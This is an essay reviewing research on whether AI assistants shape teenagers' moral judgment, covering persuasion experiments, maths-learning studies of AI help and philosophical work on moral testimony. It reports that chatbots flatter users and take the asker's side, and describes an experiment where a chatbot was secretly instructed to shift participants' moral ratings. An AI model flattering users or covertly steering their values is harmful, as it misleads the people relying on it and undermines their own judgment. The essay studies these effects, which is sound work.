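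*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, but it had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more open to both kinds of advice, while trust in AI was unrelated to how much the advice influenced them. A teenager who doubts her own judgment might therefore give an assistant's verdict a lot of weight even if she says she does not trust it.

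These studies also used older chatbots that are much less capable than current ones. If people mostly check that advice is good enough, better arguments may add little to its influence. But newer chatbots probably make fewer obvious mistakes, which would give people fewer reasons to reject their advice.

### Does the change last?

A change in moral judgment matters little for moral development if it lasts only a few minutes. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) retested its participants after two weeks. The study recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, and 47 completed the follow-up.

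Each participant rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job, and in another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same scenario again.

Each person discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to change the person's mind, largely by asking questions. The chatbot tried to make the person more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. For the other four scenarios, the conversation was about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

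The table shows the average ratings.

| Conversation | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

On average, people moved in the direction the chatbot steered them and had not moved back two weeks later. Teng and colleagues suggest that the effect grew over time, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly.

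The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. This is a weakness in the design because ratings tend to move this way without any chatbot, a pattern called regression to the mean. Suppose a student would normally rate the manager's behaviour 6, but gives it an 8 because she has just lost a job to somebody's cousin. Two weeks later, she will probably answer closer to 6 whether or not anyone has tried to persuade her. Similarly, someone who gives an unusually low rating will tend to give a higher one next time.

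The stable average for unrelated conversations does not rule this out, because falls in high first ratings could cancel out rises in low ones. An index the researchers use to compare the two kinds of conversation has the same problem. When the chatbot was trying to persuade, the index counts any movement towards the middle of the scale as success, but for unrelated conversations it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so they offset one another.

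The researchers ran a better check for regression to the mean in their supplementary material. They split the control scenarios by whether the first rating was above or below 5, and compared each set with the persuasion scenarios that had started on the same side. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved significantly more in the persuasion scenarios, both upwards and downwards, and neither set of controls had changed significantly. Regression to the mean therefore does not explain the immediate effect.

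The two-week result is less certain. For this period, the researchers compared only the second and third ratings. High-rated control scenarios had fallen significantly by the follow-up, while ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Low-rated controls had risen somewhat, but not significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings were moving in the direction the chatbot had pushed the others, the gap between them was closing.

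Suppose the chatbot lowers a rating from 7.5 to 7.0, where it stays for two weeks, while a similar control rating stays at 7.5 on the first day but drifts to 7.0 by the follow-up. The chatbot's effect would then be gone after two weeks, even though the persuaded rating never recovered. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last in both sets of scenarios, but they do not report that comparison.

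The immediate effect might also come partly from spending five minutes thinking about the teacher with the ruler, rather than from the chatbot's persuasion. Participants discussed that scenario only when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and talked about topics like cats and dogs in the control conversations. A fairer control would be a chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side.

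Participants also found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, but a person can like a chatbot and still notice such an attempt. The chatbot's effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer was weak and inconsistent, so people may rate an act differently without changing how they would respond to it.

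The study gives reasonable evidence that a short conversation designed to persuade can shift moral ratings immediately, but much weaker evidence that the shift lasts for two weeks. Ordinary assistants usually have no secret instruction to argue against the user, but a teenager may consult one every week, while these students had only four such conversations.

### Are adolescents more open to it?

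None of these experiments gave adolescents moral advice from an AI. The closest research is on influence from friends, pressure from robots, and the kinds of chatbots young people like.

In *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (2007), the psychologists Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan combined questionnaire answers from more than 3,600 people aged 10 to 30 about whether they go along with their friends or stick to their own views. Resistance to friends' influence rose steadily between 14 and 18 but changed little before or after those ages. If the same pattern holds for AI assistants, a 13-year-old would be noticeably easier to influence than an 18-year-old, who would be about as resistant as an adult.

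It may not hold for assistants, because adolescents who disagree with their friends risk losing them, whereas an assistant will answer their next question just as politely. The gap between spoken and private answers in the Sberbank experiment suggests that fear of such social consequences explains much of a human group's influence. The questionnaire also measures how people see themselves, and a 17-year-old may be keener than a 12-year-old to describe himself as independent.

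Robots appear to influence children in a way they do not influence adults. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues asked people to compare the lengths of lines while a group of small humanoid robots gave wrong answers. Adults conformed to other people but not to the robots. Children aged 7 to 9 did conform to the robots. Their accuracy fell from 87 percent alone to 75 percent with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

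The experiment suggests that resistance to machines develops some time after the age of 9, but it doesn't show when. Participants were also judging lines, which they could see for themselves. The adults in the moral advice experiments couldn't check the answer by looking, and they did move towards the AI's view. Adults' resistance to robots may therefore be weak evidence of how they, or teenagers, respond to an assistant's opinion on a broken promise.

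Adolescents also seem to like chatbots that present themselves as friends. In *"I Am Here for You"* (2025), Kim, Xie and Yang showed parents and their children aged 11 to 15 (284 pairs) two versions of a chatbot's reply to an everyday social problem. One version was affectionate and promised to be there for the user, while the other was informative and made clear that it was not human. More of the adolescents preferred the affectionate version, and they rated it more likeable and trustworthy. Those who preferred it had, on average, poorer relationships with family and friends and more stress and anxiety.

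But liking a chatbot is different from adopting its moral judgments. The adolescents found both versions about equally helpful. In the adult experiments, how much people trusted the adviser did not predict how much it influenced them, and a warm tone did not significantly change the effects of flattery. An affectionate manner might still influence teenagers indirectly, by making them return to the assistant more often.

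Adolescents may also be more open to an assistant's judgments because they have had less practice with many moral problems, so their first opinions may be weaker. A 13-year-old who has never had to decide whether to report a friend has little experience to weigh against a confident answer. Judging advice also requires some knowledge. Almost anyone would reject the fortune-telling squirrels, but a younger teenager might accept advice that an adult would recognise as bad, such as to end a friendship after one quarrel. Adolescents who worry about being wrong may also be especially glad to have a dilemma settled for them.

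However, adolescents do not accept authority on every moral question. Even small children reject a teacher's permission to hit, so a teenager is unlikely to approve of obvious cruelty just because an assistant does. If Maya sees the future of this friendship as her own business, as teenagers increasingly do, a verdict from an assistant may annoy her as much as one from her mother. She also knows her friend, so she has reasons to reject advice that were not available to participants judging a stranger's laptop sale.

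Younger adolescents are probably somewhat more open than adults to an assistant's judgments, especially on unfamiliar questions where the harm is not obvious. The case is weaker for older teenagers, who already resist their friends' influence almost as much as adults do, and both conclusions are based on analogy.

Researchers could test them directly by adapting the laptop experiment for people aged 12, 15, 18 and 25. Participants would rate everyday dilemmas, receive advice with or without reasons, and rate the dilemmas again straight away and two weeks later. The researchers would attribute the same advice to an AI assistant, a teacher or someone of the participant's own age, and a control group would receive no advice. They could then compare how much weight each age group gave the advice. If 12-year-olds gave more weight than adults to every adviser, that would suggest they are easier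 to influence in general. If they gave more weight only to the assistant, the cause would more likely be how they see AI.

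## Does handing thinking to AI weaken the ability to do it alone?

Even if an assistant gives Maya a sound verdict about the secret, she has not had to work it out. If this becomes a habit, she could lose some of her ability to judge such matters, or never fully develop it. No experiment has tested this with moral questions, but researchers have run many on mathematics, reading, writing and programming. In these subjects, people who have AI produce their answers tend to do worse once they lose access to it, while those who use it for hints or explanations usually do about as well as people without AI, and sometimes better.

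### What offloading gives and takes away

Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head to reduce the thinking a task demands. For example, a shopping list makes shopping more accurate and frees the shopper to think about something else, but it also gives her less practice at remembering things. Losing that practice hardly matters for shopping, but it matters for homework, because a teacher sets equations only so that pupils get better at solving them.

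Maya's question is partly like shopping, because she needs to know what to say to her friend on Monday, and partly like homework, because working out the answer would probably prepare her for the next such question. If she asks the assistant what to do, she gets the answer without the practice. She might use the effort she saves to plan how to apologise, or for something unrelated, such as watching videos.

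Lack of practice can make a skill fade, or it can prevent the skill from forming. A study of colonoscopies, cited in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), may be an example of fading. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain the drop. But if the doctors did lose some skill, they could probably recover it by practising, because they had once had it.

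For adolescents, the greater worry is that a skill never forms. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes using AI to apply an ability one already has from using it while the ability is still developing. Maya already knows that it is wrong to hurt people for fun, and would lose nothing if an assistant confirmed it, but she is still learning when she must keep a secret. If an assistant settled every such case for her from the age of 12, she would have no earlier ability to recover at 20, and she might not realise that anything was missing.

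Fan also points out that good work done with AI does not show whether the person is learning. To find out, researchers have to test the person without it, ideally after a delay and on new problems. Practice that feels hard often produces more lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly, so AI that makes practice easier may also make the learning less lasting.

### Maths practice with and without a chatbot

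*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment on adolescents, in which nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school received different kinds of help with mathematics in autumn 2023. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the procedure in detail. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised set problems and then took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

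The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period:

- **Books only.** Pupils had their textbook and notes.
- **GPT Base.** Pupils had a plain chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that would usually give them the solution if they asked for it.
- **GPT Tutor.** Pupils had the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

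The table shows scores out of 100. For the two chatbot groups, each score is the average for pupils who had only books plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent, or about five points out of 100. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

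Bastani and colleagues found no sign that GPT Base had harmed pupils by teaching them faulty logic, although it gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked for it. If pupils had learned its errors of logic, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones where it made them, and the researchers did not detect this. They concluded that pupils, whose most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", had mostly copied the answers without following the steps.

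The pupils who had used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Maya's impression that an assistant is helping her think may be equally unreliable.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions, so the experiment cannot show that hints alone prevented the harm. The experiment was also run at one school, with a model that is now old. It tested pupils minutes after they practised, so those who did badly may have caught up by the following week.

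### When help hurts and when it does not

AI help may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the better controlled of the two experiments on fractions, some participants solved 11 problems with a sidebar containing GPT-5, which had been given the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used it solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent in the control group. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 percent, and people who had lost the AI skipped 8 percent of the questions, while the control group skipped 1 percent.

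Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why participants skipped questions. People who get instant answers may come to expect problems to take seconds, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They also get fewer chances to discover what they can do unaided. Either could apply to a teenager who has to live with an unsettled question about a friend for several days. But participants had been told that wrong answers carried no penalty, and some may have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing the AI. The researchers tested participants immediately, so the effect may have worn off within the hour.

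Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, had 572 students study a new topic and found no overall effect of access to AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They had spent a slightly smaller share of their time writing and a slightly larger share reading and searching for information, so AI seems to have freed effort that they used for learning.

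Different tasks may partly explain why the undergraduates' results differed from the Turkish pupils'. The undergraduates needed to take in new information, which a chatbot can explain well, while the pupils needed to practise a method their teacher had already shown them. A moral question can require both new information and practice. If an assistant tells Maya that people often feel watched and humiliated after a friend shares their secret, she learns something she can use again, but if it also tells her what that means for her own case, she misses the practice of deciding for herself.

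How people use AI also seems to matter. In the fractions experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group. The undergraduates who had AI write their essays got much higher marks, but they had no advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. That result is uncertain because, by a rough calculation, the group had only about seven students.

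People chose these ways of using AI themselves, and those who ask for hints may be keener to learn. Participants in the fractions experiment who never used the AI solved 89 percent of the later problems, which suggests that the groups differed in more than their use of AI. Experiments that randomly assign people to different kinds of AI help are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments that encouraged learners to do more of the work themselves, and in four of them, learners scored higher on later tests. Fan cautions that researchers can assign people a kind of help but not how much thinking they do with it. It is therefore likely, but not established, that the outcome depends on whether people do the thinking themselves.

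Pooled results are mildly positive. Across 14 other studies, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain from AI of 0.19 standard deviations, which would put an average student ahead of about 58 percent of those without it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten studies of programming and finds a smaller gain that could be due to chance. These averages mix plain chatbots with carefully designed tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of a designed tutor by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, with 165 pupils at British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from an AI model trained for teaching solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils who had only human tutors. Google made the model, and the researchers call the trial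 exploratory.

### What happens over months

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, while a teenager may use assistants for years. One trial described by Fan gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. It compares how pupils' results changed after they began using AI with changes among pupils who never used it. Six months after starting, AI users' homework scores were 18 percent higher and they finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. Their scores on the entrance exams for high school and university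 also fell, though the full drop appeared only after about two years. The losses were greater in politics and geography than in mathematics and science, so the problem does not seem to be confined to calculation.

About four-fifths of the AI users did their homework suspiciously fast and well, and they accounted for most of the losses. Users who spent as long on homework as other pupils had similar exam results to them.

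The study covers the right ages and a useful length of time, but the effect is so large that something else may have contributed. The researchers report a fall of 1.4 standard deviations in monthly exam marks, which would take an average pupil down to about the 8th percentile. They explain that averaging marks across subjects makes the figure look bigger and that a more usual measure would roughly halve it, but even that is a very large fall. Pupils decided when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were losing interest in school. Pupils also reported their own starting dates, although teachers had told them to check when they had registered.

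*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they did worse on supervised tests but better on unsupervised ones. That combination is hard to explain unless some students were using AI to answer.

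Easy access probably encourages people to hand their thinking to AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles, and people asked for it more often when it was cheaper. Those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. Asking an assistant on her phone costs Maya nothing, whereas asking Leo might embarrass her.

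American teenagers report using AI both to avoid thinking and to support it. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,017 of them, aged 13 to 17, and 70 percent said they used AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 63 percent said they got answers, including 25 percent who used an answer unchanged, and 77 percent said they got help without direct answers, such as feedback on their own work. Two-thirds thought AI helped them understand their schoolwork, but 39 percent felt they were missing out on learning and 38 percent said they came up with fewer ideas of their own. These are teenagers' impressions, and the Turkish pupils were wrong about their own learning.

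### Moral skill as something people practise

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor begins with the machinists and artisans whose skills lost their economic value when industry automated their work. She argues that new technology could have a similar effect on moral skills, which people need to develop practical wisdom and good character. The idea that such skills require practice goes back to Aristotle, who wrote that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building. On this view, Maya learns to treat friends fairly by repeatedly noticing when one is upset, working out what she owes that friend, and doing it, though not very well at first.

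Vallor considers the effect of technology ambiguous because it can add occasions for moral practice as well as remove them. Her examples come from automated weapons, new media and social robots. A soldier whose weapon chooses its own targets has fewer decisions in which to learn restraint, but a person who reads strangers' accounts of their lives online may encounter moral problems that would never have come up at home. Likewise, an assistant could settle a quarrel for Maya, or point out a moral question in gossip she had thought harmless. Vallor doubts that market and cultural forces currently favour the better possibilities. The sycophancy experiments give this doubt some support, since people preferred the advice that made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

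She explains how moral deskilling could happen but does not show how much practice people need, or how much of it a given technology removes. In *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), Sigurd Hovd counters that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. He is writing about war, but the point could apply to a school. If pupils stopped talking to one another about their quarrels, Maya might judge less well even with all her abilities intact, because nobody would challenge her, and a researcher who tested her alone would miss the change.

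### How far does the comparison with school subjects hold?

The maths results are harder to apply to moral questions, which have no answer key. Teachers could give GPT Tutor the correct solution to every problem, and graders could count the pupils' mistakes afterwards. Nobody can give an assistant the agreed solution to Maya's quarrel, and a researcher could only assess the quality of her reasons, which raises all the difficulties of the interview and the DIT. People who rely too much on AI for moral judgments would also be slower to find out, because they wouldn't get the bad mark that a pupil who copies her homework eventually gets.

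People may also learn less from practice when feedback is slow and unclear. The nearest evidence on a social skill comes from *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 968 American adults offered support in three short text conversations with an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Among those who got advice from an AI coach after each conversation, 21.6 percent improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9 percent of those who practised without feedback.

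These participants wrote every message themselves, and the AI only commented on their attempts, so AI can apparently help people practise a skill that has no single right answer. One limit of the study is that an AI scored the conversations, although people who compared pairs also tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Another is that the researchers tested participants immediately and only with AI partners, so they do not know whether a friend in trouble would notice the difference.

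Maya's feedback comes from her friend, perhaps weeks later. If the friend stays cold after an apology, Maya may not know whether she apologised for the wrong thing, waited too long or chose the wrong words. She may therefore learn less from working through one quarrel alone than a pupil learns from a page of fractions, and so lose less by skipping it. However, serious quarrels with a close friend are rare, so she has fewer chances to practise than the pupil does. If the assistant also writes the apology, she will learn little from her friend's reaction about how well she words things herself.

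A moral problem also involves feelings and relationships, which remain after the assistant has answered. A pupil who copies a solution skips nearly the whole exercise, but Maya still has to face her friend, cope with her guilt and apologise. The comparison with copying is therefore weaker, because the assistant's verdict replaces only part of the practice. Kumar and colleagues found that people who described themselves as empathic were no better at expressing empathy, so knowing or feeling the right thing is not the whole skill. The comparison becomes closer if Maya also asks the assistant to reassure her whenever she feels guilty or to handle the conversation for her.

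The maths experiments also had control groups that spent the same time practising. Without an assistant, Maya might think hard about the quarrel, or she might resent her friend for an evening and then forget it. If she would only have resented her friend, asking an assistant would not reduce her practice and might make her consider the quarrel for longer. How often adolescents use AI also matters. Homework comes every day, while only about one in nine young Americans in Common Sense Media's earlier survey discussed feelings or personal problems with AI every week.

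Finally, most moral choices happen too fast for anyone to consult an assistant. Maya gave away the secret in a few seconds, in the middle of a conversation. She has to decide just as quickly whether to laugh at a cruel joke or own up when a teacher asks who did something. Assistants barely reduce this kind of practice, which is a reason to expect less harm than in mathematics. It also means that she has to be able to make these choices without help, unlike an adult who never learned fractions and can use a calculator.

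How much Maya would lose therefore depends partly on whether slow thinking improves quick reactions. If going over the quarrel carefully makes her hesitate the next time she is about to repeat something private, then handing that work to an assistant could weaken her judgment when she has no help. If her quick reactions come mainly from how friends and family respond to her, as Haidt's account of moral intuition suggests, an occasional verdict from an assistant should matter much less, provided she still spends her days among people who respond to what she does.

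## Is it a problem to accept a moral verdict without working it out?

An assistant may flatter Maya, and relying on it may leave her out of practice. Philosophers ask whether accepting a moral verdict on trust would be a problem even if the verdict were always correct. They call a moral claim that one person takes from another "moral testimony" and disagree about whether a mature person should simply believe it.

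### An app that is always right

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that nobody minds relying on Google Maps to find a restaurant. He then imagines Google Morals, an app that correctly answers any moral question. One of its users, Gary, wants to do the right thing but distrusts his own intuitions and has no patience for ethical theory. He looks up every moral question he faces and does what the app recommends. Gary presumably behaves better than most people, but Howell finds him troubling, unlike someone who follows a map.

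Howell finds fault with Gary's character, not with his decision to look up the answer, which may be the responsible thing to do given his doubts about his own judgment. Gary's beliefs about kindness do not come from being kind, and they may have no connection with what he feels or wants. He could learn from the app that suffering is bad and remain unmoved by it. Howell compares this to believing, on an expert's word, that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera while having no wish to hear it.

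Howell sees little wrong if Maya accepts the app's verdict only because it has more facts than she does, such as how far the secret has spread. Howell is somewhat uneasy if she explains that she values both honesty and loyalty and asks which should win in this case. Howell finds it most troubling if she asks whether loyalty matters at all, because she would then be taking her basic values from the app.

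### The argument against relying on it

The case against Gary's habit has three steps:

1. To act well, a person has to do the right thing and also grasp why it is right.
2. Accepting a verdict on trust does not give her that grasp.
3. Therefore, a person who habitually accepts verdicts on trust lacks something she needs in order to act well, even if every verdict is correct.

The conclusion is about a habit of accepting moral verdicts on trust, because someone who does so once may understand many other moral matters or may work out the reasons later. Covaci (2019) also moves from single cases to repeated deference in a doctoral thesis on the subject.

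In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) supports the first premise by adapting an example from Immanuel Kant. Two shopkeepers give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the first deserves moral credit. Hills adds a third shopkeeper, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he is not responding to what makes this right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer.

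The second premise depends on what it means to grasp a reason. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills described moral understanding as a set of six abilities. The table applies them to Maya, assuming she was wrong to pass on the secret because her friend should have been the one to decide who knew.

| Ability | What Maya can do if she has it |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | When Leo says the secret was her friend's to share, she sees why that made it wrong to repeat. |
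| Explain it in her own words | She can tell her brother why she is apologising without quoting Leo. |
| Get from the reason to the conclusion | Knowing only that her friend wants to choose who hears something, she concludes that she should not repeat it. |
| Do the same in a similar case | When a classmate sends her an embarrassing photo meant for her alone, she realises that she should not forward it. |
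| Get from the conclusion to the reason | Asked why telling was wrong, she mentions her friend's right to decide, not the risk of being found out. |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told that it is wrong to read her brother's diary, she can explain why. |

If Maya has only the app's verdict, she may still know that she did wrong. But when the photo arrives, she may not see that the two cases are alike. She could ask the app again and get another correct answer, but she would be no better prepared for the next case.

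Hills thinks people develop these abilities through practice and usually cannot get them just by being told. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* reports that Hills describes a virtuous person as her own moral compass, and someone who relies on others as merely having access to one. Anyone with an AI assistant on her phone now has access to a moral compass of sorts, though a less accurate one than Gary's.

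### Does acting well require grasping the reasons?

Howell doubts that understanding is all Gary lacks. He imagines Ursula, who reliably does the right thing, has the right feelings and gives good advice, but is bad at explaining her reasons and leaves that to others. She lacks four of Hills's six abilities, yet there is a lot to admire in her. Howell also imagines Urkel, who can explain and justify moral conclusions at length, but has no moral intuitions and gets his basic judgments from the app. Howell thinks Urkel is worse off than people with their own intuitions.

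Howell would therefore revise the first premise. In his view, a good person's moral beliefs fit together with her feelings, her motives and her other beliefs, and being able to explain them is only part of this. If he is right, researchers studying how AI affects adolescents should look at more than the reasons adolescents give, since Ursula would probably do badly in Kohlberg's interview.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa defends deference more directly in *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), arguing that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more problematic than relying on them for other beliefs. Someone who is unsure what is right might ask a friend whom she has good reason to think is a better judge. If she asks because she wants to get it right, she is already doing the right thing for a good reason. If she relied on her own weaker judgment instead, she would be taking a risk that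 often falls on someone else. Sliwa compares her to a weak swimmer who calls a friend to rescue a drowning child, a case where it would be odd to worry about whether the swimmer deserves full moral credit.

If Maya says, "I'm sorry, the app says I was wrong," her friend will probably not feel that she has received an apology, because she wants Maya herself to see what she did wrong. A drowning child, by contrast, doesn't care about the rescuer's reasons. The first premise is therefore more convincing for acts like apologising and forgiving than for rescues.

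### Can a verdict teach someone to judge?

Sliwa also rejects the second premise, because a verdict can come with its reason. If Leo tells Maya that reading out a classmate's message would be wrong because it would be cruel, she can learn from him both that it would be wrong and why, much as students learn physics from textbooks and lectures. Hills could reply that Maya may accept the reason on trust too, and still fail to recognise cruelty the next time. That is possible, but she would at least know to look for it.

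In one of Sliwa's examples, which could easily come from a school, Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl. They insist they are only teasing, but Susan worries that it is bullying, so she asks another friend. Sliwa gives two reasons for Susan to trust the answer. Susan may be biased in favour of her friends, and the person she asks may be better at telling bullying from teasing.

Susan may also learn to make the distinction herself. Sliwa compares her to a doctor who is learning to read X-rays and asks a more experienced colleague about the unclear ones. The doctor gets the right diagnosis and gradually becomes better at reading X-rays. However, she learns this way only if she looks at the X-rays too. If she just forwarded them to her colleague, she could get many correct diagnoses and learn very little.

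Hills accepts that it is fine to take moral advice if one assesses it critically. Sliwa replies that critical assessment can be the wrong thing to do when one's own reasoning is the problem. Susan doesn't want to get her friends into trouble, so she may talk herself out of good advice if she thinks any further. Similarly, a teenager who has learned to think critically about AI may use that skill to dismiss the one reply that told her she was at fault, if she badly wants to be innocent. But Sliwa's point applies only if the adviser does not share the asker's bias, and AI assistants often take the asker's side.

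Hills grants that trusting a reliable person could be a first step towards judging well. In *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation* (Hills, 2019), she distinguishes two ways of teaching: transmission, which passes on second-hand knowledge, and propagation, which gives the learner first-hand knowledge. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, argues that even if testimony cannot provide understanding, people would not necessarily understand more by ignoring it. Maya would then have no reason to avoid hearing a correct verdict, though she would have a reason to keep thinking afterwards. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks she should refuse all advice. It is less reassuring about habitual users, who may stop at the verdict, as many of the Turkish pupils apparently did with their maths answers.

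### Why deference seems odd

The argument against Gary starts from a feeling that something is wrong with him. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton University, discussed the source of this feeling in an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *Sarah McGrath: Are there moral experts?*. If a driver says he turned left because his wife has a better sense of direction, nobody is surprised. It is much stranger if he says that eating meat seems fine to him, but he is a vegetarian because his wife told him it is wrong.

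McGrath calls the second case pure moral deference. The husband knows the same facts as his wife and trusts her only because he thinks she is a better judge of right and wrong. Deference seems less odd when the other person knows more facts, or when one's own judgment is impaired. McGrath mentions Montaigne's suggestion that people in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger. Maya is too involved in her quarrel to judge it well, so it makes sense for her to ask someone outside it.

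In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath assumes moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and treats the oddness of pure deference as a puzzle for realists. If moral truths exist, some people should be better than others at finding them, and it should be reasonable to trust those people. One possible explanation for the oddness is that there are no such truths, in which case adopting someone else's moral view would be like deciding that you enjoy a dish because they do. McGrath sees nothing wrong with pure deference in principle and thinks people can gain moral knowledge from it.

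In practice, it is hard to know whom to trust on moral questions. A driver can check his wife's directions by seeing where he ends up, but he has no comparable way to check her view on eating meat. According to Sliwa, McGrath used this difficulty in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) to explain why deferring to others on moral questions seems odd. Sliwa objects that people cannot independently check their own moral judgment either, so the difficulty gives them no reason to prefer their own judgment to someone else's.

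*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, which is that moral deference looks suspicious because deferring to an equal does. For example, it would be strange to ask someone standing at the same window as you what the weather is like. If this explanation is right, it should seem less odd for a 10-year-old to defer to a parent than for one adult to defer to another.

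Sliwa thinks the best-known examples of accepting someone else's moral verdict seem odd because of faults that would be just as troubling if the question weren't moral. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. It is alarming that he needs to ask, but since he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. In another, Eleanor decides that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. Thoughtful people disagree about this, so another sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Sliwa also describes a woman who always asks her mother what to do, and blames her mother if things go badly, because she wants to avoid responsibility rather than find out what is right.

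All these faults can occur when someone consults an assistant. Eleanor's mistake may be the easiest to make, because an assistant that gives sensible answers about lying and bullying can seem just as trustworthy about eating meat. Its record on easy questions is poor evidence that it is right about a question that thoughtful people disagree about.

### When should trust give way to understanding?

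Hills, Howell and Sliwa all accept that children must begin by trusting others. Howell sees nothing even slightly bad about this in young children, who could not become moral agents without it. Erich Matthew Jones goes further and argues that philosophers should take seriously the idea that all justified moral belief ultimately rests on testimony. Howell suspects, however, that children learn less from being told moral truths than people assume. Parents mostly encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, hoping that their children will develop the right feelings and motives. An AI assistant that only answers questions does little to shape children in this way.

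Hills says that people have strong reasons to think about moral questions for themselves "once you have reached maturity as an adult". That leaves open what a 15-year-old should do. A single age limit would make little sense, because Maya will be ready to judge some questions years before others.

Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief, not where it came from, which suggests a way to tell whether Maya is still relying on trust. At 6, she believed that she should keep secrets because her mother said so. At 15, she may believe it because she knows how it feels when someone passes on one of her own. If so, she holds the same belief but is no longer deferring to her mother. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* emphasises this kind of first-hand experience and argues that Hills's account cannot explain why it matters.

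One test is whether Maya would change her view if her source changed its answer. If her mother had said that secrets do not matter, Maya might have agreed at 6, but at 15 she would probably argue. An assistant's answer can change, since a newer model may give a different verdict. If Maya's view changes whenever the assistant's answer does, she is still deferring to it.

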